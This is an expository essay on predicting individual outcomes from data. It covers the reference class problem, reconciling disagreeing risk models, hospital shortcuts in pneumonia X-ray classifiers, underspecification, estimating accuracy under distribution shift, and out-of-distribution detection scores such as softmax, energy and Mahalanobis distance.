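Suppose a county has records of 1,000 people released from prison and wants to know how likely a man named Paul is to reoffend within two years. Paul is 45, has a steady job and has been arrested 12 times. The invented records show the following.

| Group | People | Reoffended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| Employed | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| Ten or more arrests | 200 | 120 | 60% |
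| Over 40 and employed | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Over 40 with ten or more arrests | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Employed with ten or more arrests | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All three | 8 | 3 | 38% |

Every rate is counted correctly, and Paul belongs to every group. The last row uses the most information about him, but it covers only eight people. Three of them reoffended, which is plausible under any true rate from about 9% to 76%. With one or two more facts, nobody in the records would match him. If the county uses only groups of at least 50 people, it has to choose among 20%, 45% and 52%. A statistical model would combine the three facts into one number, but only under an assumption about how their effects combine, for instance that having a job lowers the odds of reoffending by the same factor at every age.

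This is the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the group of past cases whose frequency serves as the probability for the new one. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces the problem to the logician John Venn, who observed in 1866 that every individual has an indefinite number of attributes and might therefore belong to an indefinite number of classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the same ambiguity in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) quotes. Both men held that probabilities are frequencies, which makes the problem acute because Paul then seems to have at least seven probabilities.

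In 2007, Alan Hájek divided the problem into a metaphysical part, which arises for any theory that gives each event a single true probability, and a practical part, which concerns which class to use. He concluded that probabilities are always conditional on a description. We can ask for the probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but there is no such probability without some description of him. Höltgen adds that even the description does not determine the probability, because two mortality tables can give different rates for the same kind of person.

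### From groups to individuals and back

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) examines whether either of two approaches leads to a risk that belongs to one person. The usual approach takes a group's frequency and applies it to a member. A strict frequentist can do this only if the members are identical in every relevant respect, which people are not. Someone who treats probability as a personal degree of belief needs the members only to be exchangeable, meaning that nothing this person knows gives a reason to tell them apart. But that can be true of several groups at once. If Karl is about to take a statistics exam, a teacher who knows little about him could use the share of his other exams that he has failed, or the share of other students who failed statistics. Both choices are reasonable, but they will usually give different risks.

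Dawid sees no reason to expect the frequency to settle down as more facts about Karl are added, and little evidence that it does. There may therefore be no limit to call Karl's real risk. Evidence would be hard to collect, because the group of people who match Karl shrinks with added facts until only he is left.

The reverse approach starts with a forecast for each individual and checks the forecasts against what happens. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she gives. This is a weak test. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes it, but she fails if we check only the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. Dawid therefore requires calibration on every subset of days that one could pick out using the information the forecaster had at the time.

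He proves that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this stricter test, with forecasts pₖ and qₖ for the k-th case, then pₖ − qₖ approaches 0 as k grows. Group frequencies therefore determine the individual forecasts, but only in the limit. A forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people, including Paul, and still pass. Also, no method can guarantee a pass in advance.

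The result also applies only to forecasters with the same information. If one of them learns more, her forecasts will spread out around the other's. In the county's records, the 45% for people over 40 with many arrests is an average of 38% for the eight who have jobs and 46% for the other 52. Further facts would split these groups again, and if the world is deterministic, enough facts would bring each person's risk to Allport's 0 or 1. Dawid concludes that individual risk is relative to the information one takes into account, and that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks.

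His conclusion suggests that the Wisconsin court could have given a better warning by saying that a group's rate is the right forecast for a defendant only if the rate comes from the right population and the judge knows nothing relevant that the score left out.

### When good models disagree about a patient

Models that use different facts can make very different forecasts for the same patient. Stern describes a 1995 study in which Stanley Lemeshow and colleagues predicted deaths among 11,320 patients using APACHE II, the intensive-care score mentioned earlier, and another formula, MPM II. The formulas used 12 and 13 risk factors but shared only three. They were about equally well calibrated and equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. Yet the two predictions were more than 20 points apart for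 19.8% of the patients, about 2,240 people, and 10 to 20 points apart for another 19.1%.

Stern uses an example of six patients, three of whom die, to explain how this can happen. Suppose a formula puts three patients in a high-risk group, where two die, and the other three in a low-risk group, where one dies. There are nine ways to do this, all equally accurate. Each patient who dies is in the high-risk group in six of the nine and each survivor in three, so no patient is in the same group in all nine.

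He infers that such formulas are suitable for allocating a hospital's resources, where averages matter, but that doctors who use them for one patient should know that another valid formula might give a very different answer. Some of the other studies he collects are weaker evidence, because the models they compare differed in accuracy. Even the Lemeshow data do not show that the disagreement is unavoidable, because each formula ignored facts that the other used, and a formula with all 22 factors might have been better than both.

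### How two models can be reconciled

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) turn this idea into a procedure in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. They show that if two models often disagree by a wide margin, at least one of them can be improved, and that the disagreement can be used to find where.

The users first choose a tolerance ε, say 10 percentage points, and a share α of the population, say 5%. They then collect fresh cases with known outcomes and repeat the following steps:

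1. Find the cases on which the two models differ by more than ε. If these make up less than α of the population, stop.
2. Split them into cases where model A gives the higher probability and cases where model B does.
3. In each part, compare the average prediction of each model with the actual rate. The two averages are more than ε apart, so at least one of them misses the actual rate by more than ε/2.
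4. Choose the model and part with the largest error, weighted by the size of the part, and shift that model's predictions there by the amount of the error.

Suppose that A gives higher predictions than B for 1,000 of 10,000 patients, averaging 60% against 30%, and that 35% of these patients die. A is 25 points too high, so the users subtract 25 points from its prediction for each of them. If a part contains a share μ of all cases and the shift is Δ, the model's average squared error falls by

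μ(2Δ² − Δ²) = μΔ²,

which is 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.00625 here. Every round lowers the error of one model by at least αε²/16. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the process has to end, and it can end only when the models agree to within ε on all but a share α of cases.

The amount of data this takes depends heavily on α. Up to logarithmic factors, the procedure needs about 1/α² times as much data as estimating the rate in one group that makes up a share α of the population. That is 400 times as much for α = 5% and 10,000 times as much for α = 1%. The number of features the models use makes no difference. Roth and colleagues note that the procedure would need the same amount of data if the features recorded the position of every molecule in a person's body.

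Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) were the first to implement the algorithm, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They ran it on pairs of similarly accurate models for five standard datasets, one of them drawn from COMPAS, and report that it converged quickly and left the models almost identical. They also show that if one model is accurate for a sufficiently large minority group, reconciling it with models that are not makes those models more accurate for that group.

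Roth and colleagues stress that agreement between models does not make them correct. They imagine a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Someone who records only dates and rain cannot tell these worlds apart. The procedure stops once the models agree, even if both are wrong for the same reason. If neither model has data on broken legs, both can make the same wrong prediction about Professor Glotz. The guarantee also covers only the population from which the fresh cases came. Two models reconciled on national data could agree about every defendant in La Crosse and both be wrong about many of them.

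Some people also remain in the region where the models disagree. Roth and colleagues call one of them Kasey and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. Because there are few people like him, they suggest that it would be practical for an institution to send such cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever prediction is more favorable to the person. Disagreement between models would then serve as a warning, but it could reveal only differences that affect at least one of the models.

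### Choosing where forecasts should be accurate

Höltgen argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, every probability comes from a prediction method, made up of a choice of what to record about a case and a rule that turns the record into a number. These numbers are meant to predict how many events will occur in a set of cases, so a method is calibrated on a set if its predictions there add up to the number of events. He recommends deciding which sets need calibrated predictions and choosing a method that can be expected to be calibrated on them.

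The relevant sets depend on the decision. If getting wet is three times as bad for someone as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, they do better to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. To know in advance how well this policy will work, they need accurate totals of wet days among the days above 25% and among the days below it, but they don't need to know which days will be wet.

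This is a good answer for an institution. A parole board that releases everyone with a forecast below 30% can estimate how many of them will reoffend. But the board still has to choose which table to use. It would release Paul if it used the table based on age, which gives him a 25% risk, and keep him in prison if it used the table based on arrests, which gives him 60%. Both tables can be perfectly calibrated for the groups the board would release and detain. Höltgen recognizes that calibration is not enough and that more informative forecasts allow better decisions. The county could therefore prefer a table that combines several facts, as long as its groups don't become too small.

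The answer is less helpful to Paul, who has a stake in only one of the decisions. Höltgen points out that calibration for every possible combination of decisions would require perfect predictions. He concedes that we can't expect calibration over a handful of grave choices, such as treatments for breast cancer, though he thinks a good record still gives some reason to trust a single forecast. A defendant and a prosecutor could accept this and still disagree about which set of people should count.

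### A right to be an exception

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan propose to protect people in Paul's position by law or policy. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), they argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule learned from data suits a particular person, especially when a mistake would do serious harm. The decision-maker must first assess how harmful each possible decision would be, and then how individualized the rule is and how uncertain its prediction is. Individualization depends on whether the rule uses enough information about the person and whether enough of the training data is relevant to them. The greater the harm, the more individualization and certainty the decision-maker needs before following the rule.

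The Wisconsin ruling requires less than the proposed right. Judges receive general warnings about COMPAS but do not have to find that it suits the defendant in front of them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but came closer to the proposed right, since she wanted judges to evaluate on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. She added that the justices had not understood COMPAS well and had refused a brief from Northpointe.

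Honoring the right depends on who knows about the difference. If Paul's file contains a relevant fact that the formula ignores, a careful official can find it. If the fact is not in the file but Paul knows it, he can mention it at a hearing. Dawid envisages a similar process, in which a statute lists the characteristics that a risk score may use and a person can appeal by making a good case that the list omits something relevant. That may be difficult. If Paul has recently become his mother's only caregiver, there may be no data on how much this lowers his risk, and the judge would have to guess.

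If nobody knows about the difference, the court won't find it, however carefully it examines Paul. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files and say the same things at their hearings, and that 60 of them would reoffend if released. The other 40 are exceptions to the prediction that a person with this file will reoffend, but the court cannot tell who they are. It can still decide that a 60% chance is too uncertain to justify years in prison, but to protect the 40 this way it would have to release all 100.

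## The X-ray classifier that recognized the hospital

The court could not pick out the exceptions among 100 defendants because their files left something out. An X-ray image can have the opposite problem of including information unrelated to the patient's illness. The machine, the technician's markers and the software that stores the file all leave traces that differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a neural network could use such traces to predict pneumonia. The network scored very well on new patients, as long as they came from the hospitals that supplied its training sample.

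### Three hospital systems

The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

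Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used Indiana images only for testing. None of the test patients were in the training data. The table gives each network's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
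|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined patients, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital, about the same as the networks trained on one. The high combined score came from comparisons between hospitals. At the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient have the sick one at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. Suppose that a rule ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient and ignores the lungs. It gets those pairs right, gets about 2% wrong and ties on the other 25%, which count half, so it scores about

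0.73 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.86.

When the researchers tried this rule on the test images, it scored 0.861. The network scored 0.931 despite its modest scores within each hospital, so it must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly.

The researchers trained another network to name the hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left and right. Cropping it out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

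Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

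The difference in pneumonia rates had inflated the combined network's home score, and the table suggests that the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana was not a loss of skill. The network did better in Indiana than either of the other networks, and no worse than it had done within either of its own two hospitals. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. That rarity also limited the network's practical value. At a threshold that caught 38 of the 39 cases, only 1.3% of the patients it flagged had pneumonia.

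### Changing only the pneumonia rates

The hospitals differed in other ways that could have affected these scores. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average than those at NIH, and its labeling software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. To isolate the effect of the pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues assembled five samples of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals, then trained and tested a network on each sample.

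| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When NIH and Mount Sinai had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those two hospitals. Unequal rates raised its score on the NIH and Mount Sinai images, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. A fixed tendency to rate Mount Sinai patients as sicker could not produce this pattern, because it would lower the score when NIH had more cases. The networks must have learned from their training samples which hospital's images to rate as more suspicious. The researchers set the rates themselves, so the pattern is strong evidence that the imbalance caused the higher scores.

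The evidence that the imbalance made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. The confidence intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the most lopsided one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The lopsided samples also took nearly all their pneumonia cases from one hospital, so the networks trained on a narrower range of examples of the disease, which may have reduced their performance even without any shortcut. The experiment also doesn't show which marks in the images the networks used.

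### A shortcut that works in every hospital

Developers usually guard against misleading results by testing a classifier on cases they held out of training, as Zech and colleagues did. But held-out images from Mount Sinai have the same tokens as training images from Mount Sinai and come from a population with the same pneumonia rate. A network that relies on the tokens therefore does well on both, and its held-out score does not show which features led to its correct answers.

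Testing at another hospital can expose a shortcut that works only at the first, but some shortcuts work almost everywhere. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them and treat the others at home. One of the programs learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

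Any hospital that treats asthma patients this way would produce the same pattern, so the rule could pass an external test. The rule becomes dangerous if doctors follow its prediction and send these patients home. Using the classifier would then cause a concept shift, because patients with the same features would have different odds of death without the treatment that made them low-risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But the researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it. They could also have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia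 might also have received unusually intensive care, and the networks might have learned a similar pattern for them.

Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 patients to fit a more accurate model that doctors could still inspect. Its graphs show how each feature, and some pairs of features, affect the predicted risk. They showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. A doctor can correct the model by deleting or redrawing such a graph. Because the pattern is real in the records, the corrected model would probably score slightly worse on held-out patients, even though it would be safer to use.

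Zech and colleagues give a similar example from X-rays. Images of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube inserted to treat it. A network that detects the tube may score well in every hospital but miss emergency room patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Fifty networks with the same score

The asthma pattern appeared in several kinds of model because the records supported it. In other cases, the training sample doesn't determine which rule a classifier learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out cases. The classifier the developers get may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

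Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days that someone stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, and more data from those weeks would not help to choose between them. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 4.5%.

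D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random starting numbers. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A network's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

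Ten identically trained networks for detecting eye disease in diabetic patients also differed more from one another on images from a camera type missing from their training than on the standard test images. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. The test had only 287 images from the new camera, so it is stronger evidence that the networks differed than of how much they differed.

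Pairs of the 50 ImageNet networks disagreed on 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. Such disagreement could serve as a warning, but it would not warn of errors that all the models share, such as the asthma rule. The same limit applies to the risk models that Roth and colleagues reconciled.

### Averages that hide failing groups

Good average accuracy at a new hospital can hide a problem. Earlier studies had found that classifiers with higher accuracy on data from their training sources usually also have higher accuracy on data from other sources, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Some researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, using 1,800 networks that sorted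 chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. They trained the networks on images from four sources and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Accuracy on the four training sources and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of +0.86.

The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a set of test images on which the correlation was reversed. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in this set. For both correlations to hold, the better networks must have gained, on average, more than three times as much accuracy on the remaining images as they lost on these.

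An algorithm that searches so many images for failures might find some by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of networks for the search and another for the final correlation. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of images and was almost zero in the most frequently misclassified images, so the reversal was not just a matter of difficult cases. Still, a correlation of −0.60 is a tendency and does not mean that the ranking of the networks was completely reversed. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, also describes a possibility in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, where she says the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

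*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) shows that a classifier's overall score can hide weaker performance on some patients, even within a single hospital's data. The study used notes from patients' earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, these notes alone gave an AUROC of 0.75. A network given only the X-rays scored 0.91 among the quarter of patients with the lowest prior risk, where doctors probably need the least help, but 0.81 among the quarter with the highest.

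The researchers also paired patients who had a finding with patients who lacked it but whose notes implied the same risk. The network did worse on these pairs for all 13 findings. It may have been inferring the patient's medical history from the image. Two chronically ill patients may also be harder to tell apart, even for a network that uses only signs of the disease.

Researchers cannot always find the cause of a drop in performance. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for detecting COVID-19 whose AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. Age, sex, severity of illness and type of equipment did not explain the fall. When the researchers resampled the training data and retrained the network 200 times, it averaged 0.71 on the first test set and 0.66 on the second.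 The original 0.76 may therefore have been partly luck, but each resampled training set also contained fewer distinct patients, which could have lowered the scores.

A classifier's performance on one outside test is therefore weak evidence of its performance on another. Teney, Lin and colleagues had already found real datasets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on outside data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports that, after controlling for accuracy on familiar data, a language model's success on one outside test could go with either success or failure on another, depending on the model and the pair of tests.

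### Estimating accuracy without new labels

A hospital could test a classifier before adopting it by having radiologists label a few hundred of the hospital's own images. But labels are expensive and conditions keep changing, so researchers have looked for ways to use unlabeled images to predict a drop in accuracy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence. It uses the network's confidence, for example the probability it gives to its chosen label, and has three steps:

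1. Measure the network's error rate on held-out, labeled cases from home.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the same share of those cases falls.
3. Count the share of unlabeled new cases that fall below this threshold. This is the predicted error rate.

Suppose a network misreads 200 of 1,000 held-out X-rays, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 200 of the 1,000. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 300 of 1,000 images from a new hospital, the predicted accuracy there is 70%. The method assumes only that the number of low-confidence images still equals the number of errors, so the 300 low-confidence images need not be the ones the network misreads.

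This worked well on many image collections. For ImageNet classifiers tested on newly collected photographs and on artistic versions of familiar objects, the best version's accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with at least 5.8 points for the older methods. The average error was larger, from 7 to 18 points across four datasets, when the new images showed subgroups missing from the training sample, such as new breeds of a familiar animal. The other methods did even worse on those datasets.

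Shortcuts are a particular concern because they can make a network confidently wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that their method remains accurate in a simple mathematical model where only a shortcut's reliability changes, but it overestimates accuracy if the range of the genuine feature also shrinks. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they failed on datasets whose subgroups involved strong shortcuts. Zech's study describes roughly that situation, so a hospital should be cautious about relying on confidence alone.

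Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks instead of one. Whether two networks give the same answer is observable without labels. The researchers plotted each pair's agreement on new images against its agreement at home. They found that when these points lay close to a straight line, the networks' accuracies did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. The percentages first have to go through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. If the agreement line has slope a and intercept b, the prediction for a network is

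Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(home accuracy) + b.

On a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original test set, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A refined version of the method had average errors of about 0.3 to 2 points on seven of the eight shifts where the agreement points lay close to a line, and 3.9 on the other. Its main advantage is that users can check how closely the agreement points fit a line before trusting the prediction. For tumor images from a new hospital, they were widely scattered, a sign that the prediction might be unreliable. The average error there was 5.5 points, still less than half that of average thresholded confidence. Baek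 and colleagues observed the pattern for neural networks but found that the two lines did not coincide for other kinds of classifier. Salaudeen's results show that even a correct estimate of a classifier's average performance can hide a group for which it does badly.

### Two worlds with the same X-rays

No improvement to these methods can make them work for every kind of shift. Suppose that a classifier diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a certain shadow. At its home hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 160 (80%) of them and in 80 (10%) of the others, so the classifier makes 120 mistakes, missing 40 sick patients and diagnosing pneumonia in 80 healthy ones. At a new hospital, where nobody has checked the diagnoses, 450 of 1,000 patients have the shadow, and there are at least two possible explanations for the increase.

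In one scenario, an example of covariate shift, more patients have a shadow than at the hospital where the classifier was trained, but a shadow is just as likely to indicate pneumonia. Two-thirds of the patients with a shadow have pneumonia, as do about 5% of those without. About 329 patients have pneumonia, and the classifier misses 29 of them.

In the other world, the disease looks the same as before but is more common. If half the patients have pneumonia, the shadow appears in 80% of 500 sick patients and 10% of 500 healthy ones, so 450 patients again have a shadow. The probability of pneumonia given a shadow has risen from two-thirds to eight-ninths, so the relation between input and answer has changed. The classifier now misses the 100 sick patients who have no shadow.

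The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so a method that uses only the home data and the new inputs must return the same estimate in both. Its estimate of the number of missed cases will be off by at least 35 in one of the two worlds, even with better statistics or a larger network.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example and prove a general result. Let P_home and P_new be the distributions of X-rays x and labels y at the two hospitals. Without assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy at the new hospital from P_home(x, y) and P_new(x) only if these, together with what we know about the type of shift, determine P_new(y | x). If we know that the shift is purely a covariate shift, and that every kind of input at the new hospital also occurred at home, we can calculate the accuracy by reweighting the home cases. If we know that only the frequency of the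 disease has changed, we can do the same with different weights. But we can't tell from the X-rays which assumption is right.

A few labels can usually distinguish the two worlds. If radiologists establish the true diagnosis for 100 randomly chosen patients, they should find about 33 with pneumonia in the first world and 50 in the second, a difference well above the standard error of about 5.

### One X-ray and a thousand

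If a shift does affect the inputs, it is much easier to detect in a large group than in one patient. Suppose that a program gives every X-ray a score that follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at home. At the new hospital the mean is 0.2. The difference between a random new score and a random home score has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC for recognizing a single foreign image is

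Φ(0.2 / √2) ≈ 0.56,

which is barely better than guessing. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of home images would flag only 7.4% of the new ones.

The average of 1,000 independent scores varies much less. Its standard deviation is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so a shift of 0.2 gives a z-score of

0.2 × √1,000 ≈ 6.3.

Chance alone would produce an average this high less than once in a billion times. The hospital could be almost certain that its images as a group differ from the training sample and still have almost no idea which individual images are unusual.

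A high z-score also doesn't mean the difference matters. With 100,000 images, a shift of only 0.02 standard deviations would produce the same z-score of 6.3, and the cause could be a harmless change in how the hospital compresses its files. The alarm is a reason to label some recent cases and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. That would show whether the classifier still works on average, but not whether it is right about a particular patient.

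Some shifts are large enough to recognize from one image. The network trained to identify hospitals correctly identified most of Indiana's X-rays, though it had seen other Indiana images in training. But a detector that flagged every image from Indiana would not have helped the doctors choose which diagnoses to check.

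## A cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane

A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" cannot correctly label a photograph of an airplane. The easiest way to build a detector that flags such photographs is to reuse numbers the classifier has already computed. Li and colleagues argue that this approach has a basic flaw, because a network trained only to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes both from airplanes. Yet many detectors of this kind score well in tests, and they do best on large networks with much broader training.

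### Three scores from one network

The last layer of a neural network computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, as a weighted sum of the numbers h in the learned representation of an image x. The *softmax* function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j).

If the logits are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probability of a cat is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. The denominator includes only cat and dog, so 88% is the probability of a cat assuming the picture shows one or the other, and the airplane picture shows neither.

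The simplest detector flags an input if its largest softmax probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* tested this rule on images, text and speech. A network for handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% when the input was random noise. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so the rule still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The rule worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data, with an AUROC of 0.75 for newsgroup posts on subjects missing from training and 0.61 for words from blogs when the network had learned from newspaper articles.

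Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. Logits of (2, 0) and (10, 8) both give 88%, although the second pair is much higher. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, the *energy*:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k).

The two pairs of logits have energies of −2.13 and −10.13. The first looks more foreign because a detector flags inputs with high energy. The logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, and adding that logit cancels out the overall level of the logits. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a network gave an ordinary photograph a confidence of 1.00 and a foreign one 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

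On six foreign datasets, energy reduced the average FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of inputs like those in the training sample. This is at best a tendency, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing the probabilities.

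A third kind of detector skips the logits and looks at the representation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average representation μ_c of each class in the training sample, and a matrix Σ that describes how cases spread around these averages. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class:

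M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Suppose h has two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input 3 units from the class average on both gets a score of (3/3)² + (3/0.5)² = 37. The second number contributes 36 of the 37 because ordinary cases vary little there. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with photographs of house numbers, FPR@95 was 67.5% using the largest softmax probability and 45.5% using the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis figure fell to 3.6% when Lee and colleagues slightly altered each image before scoring it and combined distances from several layers of the network.

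### Confidence far from the training data

Suppose the logits are proportional to an input's distance from some starting point, and an input with logits (2, 0) moves five times as far from that point in the same direction. The logits become (10, 0), and the probability of a cat rises from 88% to 99.995%. The network is now almost certain that the input is a cat, even though the input is much less like anything in the training sample.

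Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a large class of networks. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. There the logit of class k is

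z_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed numbers for that region. The gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α, so the largest probability approaches 1. The proof excludes only rare directions in which classes tie, and regions where two classes have the same v_k, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network.

Energy does not solve this problem, because in the example it falls from −2.13 to −10.00, which makes the distant input look more ordinary. A distance score would normally flag this input, because its representation also moves away from the class averages.

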